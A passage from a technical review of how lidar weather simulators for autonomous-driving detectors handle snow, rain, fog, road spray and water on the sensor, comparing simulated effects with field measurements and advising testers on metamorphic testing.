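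Yang and Bos also rank the detector types. The voxel detectors, led by SECOND, scored highest, ahead of PointPillars, PV-RCNN and Part-A². They suggest that grouping points into cells filters out stray flakes, and that preset anchor boxes help. But they rank the detectors by AP in snow, which doesn't show how much AP each one lost to snow. On WADS-3D, the ranking also reflects how well each KITTI-trained detector handles data from an Ouster sensor. They class Part-A² as point-based, although it uses voxels, and its anchor-free version had the highest score on altered scans in Kong and colleagues' benchmark. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which design resists snow.

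### Other omissions and their likely effect

| Effect | Usual simplification | Likely error in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Road spray | None simulated | Too few false objects |
| Wet paint | Unchanged, or dimmed by a fixed share | Echoes from cars somewhat too strong |
| Water, ice or mud on the sensor | A clean cover | Too lenient, sometimes by a lot |
| Patchy fog | The same α for every beam | Average loss too large, worst losses too small |
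| The sensor's own signal processing | The strongest peak wins | Either direction, depending on the sensor |
| Several returns per beam | Only one reported | Too harsh |
| Water or fog that stays in place | New random particles in each scan | Too lenient for detectors that combine scans |

The entry for wet paint is the least certain because the size of the effect on a car is unclear. *Weather Classification Using an Automotive LIDAR Sensor* lists wet and snow-covered targets among the ways weather affects a lidar, and *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* reports weaker returns from metal poles and signs in rain than in snow.

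### Spray behind moving vehicles

Spray needs only a wet road, so it is much more common than the weather that most simulators imitate. In *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles*, Walz, Bijelic and colleagues (2021) estimate that roads in North America and Europe are wet enough for spray about 100 times a year, compared with 12 dense fogs and 13 blizzards. They fitted a car with a 100-litre water tank and spray nozzles, and had it overtake a test car and pull in front. At 100 km/h, an HDL-64E lidar recorded a tail of false points 22 metres long behind the spraying car. The PV-RCNN detector reported objects inside the tail, and did so more often at higher speeds.

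LISA doesn't simulate spray, which may explain why its rain causes a different kind of error from real rain. On Waymo, Huang and colleagues found that Voxel R-CNN's precision fell from 44.8% in sunny scenes to 32.3% in real rain, while its recall fell only from 84.1% to 80.0%. The scenes differ, but the detector's main problem in real rain seems to have been false detections. When Li and colleagues applied LISA's rain to KITTI, recall fell by 24.9 points. A tester who uses LISA and checks only for missed cars would overlook false detections, which seem to be the more common error in real rain.

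Spray also hides the vehicle that causes it. For *SemanticSpray++* (Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues, 2024), a test car followed 20 to 30 metres behind a car or van on a wet airfield at 50 to 130 km/h. The number of lidar points on the leading vehicle fell as speed and spray increased.

The false points alone lower detectors' average precision (AP) by only a few points. In 2023, Piroli and colleagues used a neural network to delete spray points before detection, which raised the mean AP of three detectors from 63.78 to 69.45. Fine-tuning the detectors on a few spray-free scans from the same test car raised it to 88.79 without the filter, and adding the filter then gained only 2.4 points. Most of the original loss therefore came from the change of sensor position and surroundings, not from spray. The filter can't restore the points that spray hid, so the full effect of spray is probably larger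 than the filter's gain.

Simulating spray requires each vehicle's speed, which a single scan doesn't show. Huang and colleagues used a game engine to model water thrown forwards, sideways and off the tyre tread, with random gusts of wind. *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023) generates spray particles inside a driving simulator, where every vehicle's speed is already available.

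Cars also throw up snow. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes tests in Finland and Sweden in which swirling snow left gaps in the scan ahead of and behind the test car. In cold weather, exhaust can form a visible cloud too. *Detection of Condensed Vehicle Gas Exhaust in LiDAR Point Clouds* (2022) cites an experiment in which, at low temperatures, the lidar recorded fewer points from a car and more from its exhaust.

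### Water on the sensor

A drop on the sensor's cover can interfere with detection more than thousands of drops in the air, because the laser has to pass through it. In tests by Walz and colleagues, drops blocked so much of a VLP-32C's view that PV-RCNN couldn't detect the car directly ahead. The HDL-64E on the same roof stayed clear because its whole body spins and throws the water off. Two sensors in the same spray can therefore give opposite results for a reason unrelated to the detector.

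In *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives*, Pao, Howorth and colleagues (2024) placed single drops on plastic covers with four coatings. Each drop acted as a small lens that bent the beam away from its target. In their ray-tracing simulation, a 1-millimetre drop on a water-repellent cover cut the light reaching a detector from 91% to 10%. Ordinary water-repellent coatings performed worst because they hold the water in round drops. A coating that let water spread out did better, and an extremely repellent one that makes drops bounce off did best. A smooth film of water mainly weakened the signal but could also shift an object's apparent position.

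Mud on the sensor is even worse. *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* reports that a sensor fully covered in mud lost up to 99.9% of its points on a test target.

A tester could imitate a water drop on the sensor by removing or dimming the points in a small patch of directions and keeping the patch there for several seconds. The size of the patch would depend on the sensor's optics, so the tester should measure it with a real drop.

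### Three lidars in the same weather

For *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues (2022) left three lidars on an airfield in Darmstadt, Germany, for six months, next to instruments that measured rain and visibility. They counted false points in the air and the points still detected on 50%-reflective boards 50 to 66 metres away. All three sensors work on the same principle and at similar wavelengths, but their false points had little in common.

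| Sensor | Visibility at which false points appear in fog | Distance of most false points in fog | False points per beam in heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blickfeld Cube 1 | Below 2,500 m | 3–10 m | Over 20% |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Below 800 m | 0.2–0.5 m | Similar to the Velodyne |
| Velodyne VLP-16 | Practically none | – | About 0.15% |

Linnhoff and colleagues attribute the differences to each manufacturer's signal processing, which outsiders don't know. A simulator that models the air correctly can therefore still produce the wrong scan. Hahner and colleagues' fog model, which spreads false points between about 2.5 and 10 metres, would suit the Blickfeld but be quite wrong for the other two sensors. LISA's false-point rate of 1–2% per beam at 10 mm/h is roughly ten times too high for the Velodyne.

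The results from the boards also help to decide between the two rain formulas. Under Goodin and colleagues' formula, 1.9% of the echo from 50 metres remains in rain of 10 mm/h, and about 0.003% remains at 50 mm/h. But the sensors only began to lose points on the boards at around 10 mm/h, and the Ouster and Blickfeld never completely lost the board at 50 metres. Under the 1985 formula, 67% remains at 50 mm/h, which is much easier to reconcile with these results.

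In fog, by contrast, detection of the boards dropped rapidly once visibility fell to about 2,000 metres. By the standard attenuation formula, an echo from 50 metres should still keep 86% of its strength at that visibility. The instrument that measured visibility faced away from the lidars and reported one-minute averages, so the fog in front of the sensors may have been thicker than the readings showed. If it wasn't, simulated light fog is far too mild, and light fog is where testers most expect detections to stay the same.

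Snow at the measured rates removed almost no points from the boards. The number of false points at a given snowfall rate differed more than 20-fold between days, perhaps because the flakes differed or snow had built up on a sensor. A simulation of "1 mm/h of snow" therefore represents only one of many possible conditions at that rate.

The Blickfeld can report up to three echoes per beam, so it could detect both a raindrop and the car behind it. However, second echoes came from the boards in fewer than 0.3% of the beams in fog and usually fewer than 4% in rain, so they recovered few points. Leaving out multiple returns makes a simulation too harsh, but only slightly for this sensor.

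### Patches that stay in place

Real fog and rain also vary over short distances and times. Linnhoff and colleagues recorded rain that rose from 4 to over 10 mm/h and fell back within 20 seconds. Suppose half of the beams pass through fog with an α of 0.01 per metre and half through fog with an α of 0.03. At 50 metres, echoes in the two halves keep 37% and 5% of their strength, or 21% on average. Uniform fog with the average α of 0.02 leaves only 14%. A uniform model therefore removes too much light overall, but too little from a car behind a dense patch.

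How long something blocks the lidar's view matters for detectors that combine several scans, like the one Tang and colleagues used. If random drops hide a point in 30% of scans, independently each time, the chance that they hide it in five scans in a row is about 0.2%. A drop that stays on the sensor's cover can block the same direction in all five. Drawing new particles for every scan is fairly realistic for falling rain, but it makes tests with spray, fog banks and dirt too easy. Reusing the same prepared snow discs from Hahner and colleagues for every scan makes the flakes move with the car, so they block the same directions for too long.

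### Simulators that learn from real weather

A simulator can learn these effects from real recordings instead of adding them one at a time. Vivek Anand and colleagues did this in two 2026 papers, *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* and *ReaLiTy and LADS*. In both, LISA first adds the false points and deletes the weak ones. A neural network then gives every point a new intensity based on its range, the angle at which the beam hits the surface, and the material's typical reflectance.

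The network learns from real snow in CADC and real rain in Boreas, a driving dataset recorded over several seasons. During training, a second network tries to tell its intensities from real ones, and a penalty applies whenever they stray from

I = ρ · cos θ · exp(−2αR) / R

where ρ is the reflectance and θ the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface. This is a loose constraint. Received power should fall with R², not R, unless the sensor corrects for distance. The first paper also prints the 1985 rain formula without its units, decibels per kilometre, and fixes the rate at 30 mm/h. If a program used the result per metre without converting it, the penalty would push practically every intensity to zero. Anyone who reuses the method should check this in the code.

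The network changes only the intensities. LISA still determines which points are missing, so its problem of deleting faint points in dry weather may carry over.

The accuracy test by Anand and colleagues shows that the network can reproduce a sensor's intensities, but not that it can add snow to a clear scan correctly. They had no clear scans to pair with the snowy scans from CADC or the rainy scans from Boreas, so they had the network turn snowy scans into snowy scans and rainy scans into rainy scans. The mean squared errors were 0.0010 for snow and 0.0003 for rain, on a scale where 1 is the maximum intensity. For snow, that is a typical error of about 3% of full scale, which is not negligible when most echoes are weak.

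The rain test for detection used only KITTI-Rain, which is itself simulated. The snow test in *ReaLiTy and LADS* used real CADC scans. PV-RCNN had an AP of 6.8 for cars when trained on clear KITTI scans and 28.4 when trained on the same scans with generated snow. Some of this large gain may again come from imitating CADC's sensor rather than its snow. A fair control would be to train the network on the clear drives that Tang and colleagues matched to CADC and measure how much of the gain remains.

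LADS, the dataset that comes with the second paper, is convenient for metamorphic testing because it already contains snowy and rainy versions of scans from SemanticKITTI, nuScenes and a virtual city. These follow-up scans keep the original file names, so each can be matched to its source.

A simulator that learns from data may produce more realistic scans, but it is harder to trust as a test. With a physical model, a tester can run the zero-severity check or trace a missing point to a particular flake, but neither is possible with a network trained on one dataset's weather. The network may also have learned how snow-covered cars reflect light, in which case it would brighten clean cars without changing their shape. *OmniLiDAR* (2026) generates scans from text prompts and covers changes of weather, sensor and vehicle type in a single model. If it creates a new scene instead of altering a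 recorded one, testers have no source scan with which to compare the detections.

A tester who uses learned weather effects can run the detector on three versions of each scan: the original, the output of LISA alone, and the output of LISA with the learned intensities. If the detector misses a car only in the third version, the learned intensities caused the violation, and the tester should compare them with real recordings from the same sensor before concluding that the detector is at fault.
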